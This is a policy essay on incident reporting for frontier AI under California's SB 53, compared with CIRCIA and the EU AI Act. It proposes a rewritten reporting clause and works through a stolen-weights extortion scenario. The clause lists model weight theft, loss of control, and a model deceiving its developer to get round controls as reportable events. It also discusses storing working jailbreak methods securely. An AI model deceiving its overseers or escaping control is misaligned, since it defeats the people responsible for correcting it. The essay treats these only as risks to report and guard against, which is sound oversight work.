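CIRCIA requires CISA to store reports at least as securely as federal systems rated "moderate impact", a category for information whose loss would do serious harm. A collection of working jailbreaks might belong in the "high impact" category, which covers severe or catastrophic harm. Another federal law, on infrastructure information that companies volunteer, punishes officials who wilfully leak it. They can face a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office, according to the legal site PolicyRisk. SB 53 sets no specific security standard and no penalty for leaks.

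Limits on what reports must contain should depend on the kind of detail. Speakers at CISA's meetings worried about a government store of companies' system designs, security controls and unfixed vulnerabilities, and the agency was open to suggestions for asking for less. Mascellino reports that in November CISA introduced a form with more detailed questions about attackers' methods, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of those methods. The answers help officials connect one attack with others, but a thief would usually learn less from them about how to repeat the attack than from a description of the victim's defences.

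AI has no equally accepted catalogue. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes and that nobody has applied any of them to all its entries. Until an accepted catalogue exists, a law could let the developer keep the working method but require the developer to show it to officials on request. Officials would then depend on the developer to preserve it honestly.

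### Checks on reports from outsiders

An authority could ask outsiders who report incidents to provide evidence, identify themselves and disclose any interest in the outcome. It could also let the developer respond before passing a report to other agencies, and penalise statements that the sender knows to be false. SB 53's reporting clause includes none of these checks.

Badly designed checks would drive away the best sources. Insiders may not want to give their names, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside firms that evaluate models have no protection from retaliation. The authority should therefore store identities separately and accept anonymous reports that come with good evidence. Giving developers a right of reply could also alert one that is hiding an incident, so officials may need to secure its logs before asking for a response.

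### One report for several authorities

A developer should not have to write several versions of the same incident report. CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it has already made a legally required report to another federal agency. That report must contain substantially similar information on a similar timetable, and the agencies must have an agreement to share it. But the draft rule identified no existing requirement that would qualify, as Fein and colleagues note. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

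Requiring a single report to one agency can also reduce the number of places attackers could steal it from. That advantage disappears if the agency forwards the report to all the other agencies, and CIRCIA requires federal agencies to pass cyber incident reports to CISA within 24 hours.

Legal protection is the harder problem. CIRCIA's ban on regulatory use of reports does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rule by filing with CISA. A company can therefore avoid filing a second report, but that regulator can then use information from the first one against it, even though the report itself remains inadmissible as evidence. To make reporting convenient without discouraging candour, a law has to state that the protection still applies when a report is shared with another regulator.

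The FRONTIER Act would simplify reporting by overriding the rules in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill does not make this override depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down those duties, the states could still be barred from enforcing their own.

### SB 53's reporting clause, rewritten

The following version combines these remedies. Its $10 million maximum comes from an earlier draft of SB 53, and the other figures are illustrative.

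1. **Events.** A frontier developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer to get round controls, even if nobody has been hurt. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count while the model stays inside the test environment.
2. **First notice.** The developer has 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe the event happened, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. The notice gives the date, the kind of event, whether the danger continues and a person to contact.
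3. **Outside warnings.** A developer that receives written evidence of a reportable event must assess it within seven days and record its conclusion. If it does not, the 72 hours start then.
4. **Full report.** Within 30 days of the notice, the developer explains how it found the event, how long that took, what warning signs came earlier, whom it has told and how it will fix the problem. It keeps any working attack method for officials to inspect.
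5. **Records.** The developer monitors its frontier models during training, testing and internal use. It keeps the logs for two years, where the models cannot alter them. A court may presume that missing logs would have counted against it.
6. **Protection.** Nobody may use a truthful report, or documents written solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer. All other records remain available.
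7. **Penalties.** A large developer that hides an event owes up to $10 million. One that reports late, before the Office of Emergency Services asks about the event, owes $100,000 for each day of delay, up to $3 million, and keeps the protection in clause 6. A threat from an extortionist does not end this right.
8. **Storage and lessons.** Only officials who need a report may see it. The Office may warn other developers without naming the source. It publishes the lesson once a fix exists, or after a year at the latest, and leaves out the method.
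9. **Outside reports.** The Office reads every report that comes with evidence, asks about conflicts of interest and protects the sender's identity. Only a knowingly false report brings a penalty.
10. **Copies.** A report to another authority counts if it meets the same deadlines and covers the same points. Clause 6 still applies to it.

### The stolen weights under both versions

Suppose again that thieves copy a leading model's weights from a developer with $10 billion in revenue. The developer finds strong evidence of the theft on a Monday, and nobody has been hurt. The table covers only California law.

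| | SB 53 today | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report the theft | None unless death or injury results | Yes |
| First notice | None | Thursday |
| Full report | None | Within 30 days of the notice |
| Most the thieves can charge a developer that has reported | No report is due | $16m |
| Most they can charge a developer that has hidden the theft | $16m | $20m, or $16m after a late report |
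| If the stolen model later causes a death | A report may be due for the first time | The state has known about the theft from the start |

The rewritten clause mainly benefits the public. Officials would know by Thursday that someone outside the developer's control has the model, and could warn other developers while they look for the same intruder. The thieves would have almost as much leverage over an honest developer, because they could still threaten to tell its customers or publish the weights.

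Suppose the developer hides the theft, and the thieves make their demand on Wednesday of the following week, when its notice is already six days late. If the developer pays them, it still has a 60% chance of a $10 million fine, or $6 million on average. If it reports the theft that day, it owes $600,000, and the thieves can no longer demand the extra $4 million that the missed deadline added to their price.

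The clause still has two weaknesses. If the report is protected, hiding the incident costs the developer $14 million on average and reporting it costs $10 million. But if the developer's lawyers expect a federal court to obtain the report anyway, reporting could cost nearly $40 million, and the developer would stay silent. The late fee is also too low to deter some deliberate delays. With a 5% chance of exposure during a month's delay, a developer that would gain more than about $6 million by waiting would still do better to wait. A larger fine would help with both problems but would give extortionists more leverage.

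The Office of Emergency Services would also need people who can interpret the reports it receives. The expert report behind SB 53 warned that governments might lack the resources to monitor incident reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

California's amnesty would not bind the EU either. A developer that had signed the Code of Practice and missed its five-day deadline could settle with California for $600,000 and still face a European fine, so the thieves could keep demanding up to $136 million. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, one report could reach authorities in both the US and the EU, but the developer could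 not safely file it unless the EU also reduced its fines for late reports.
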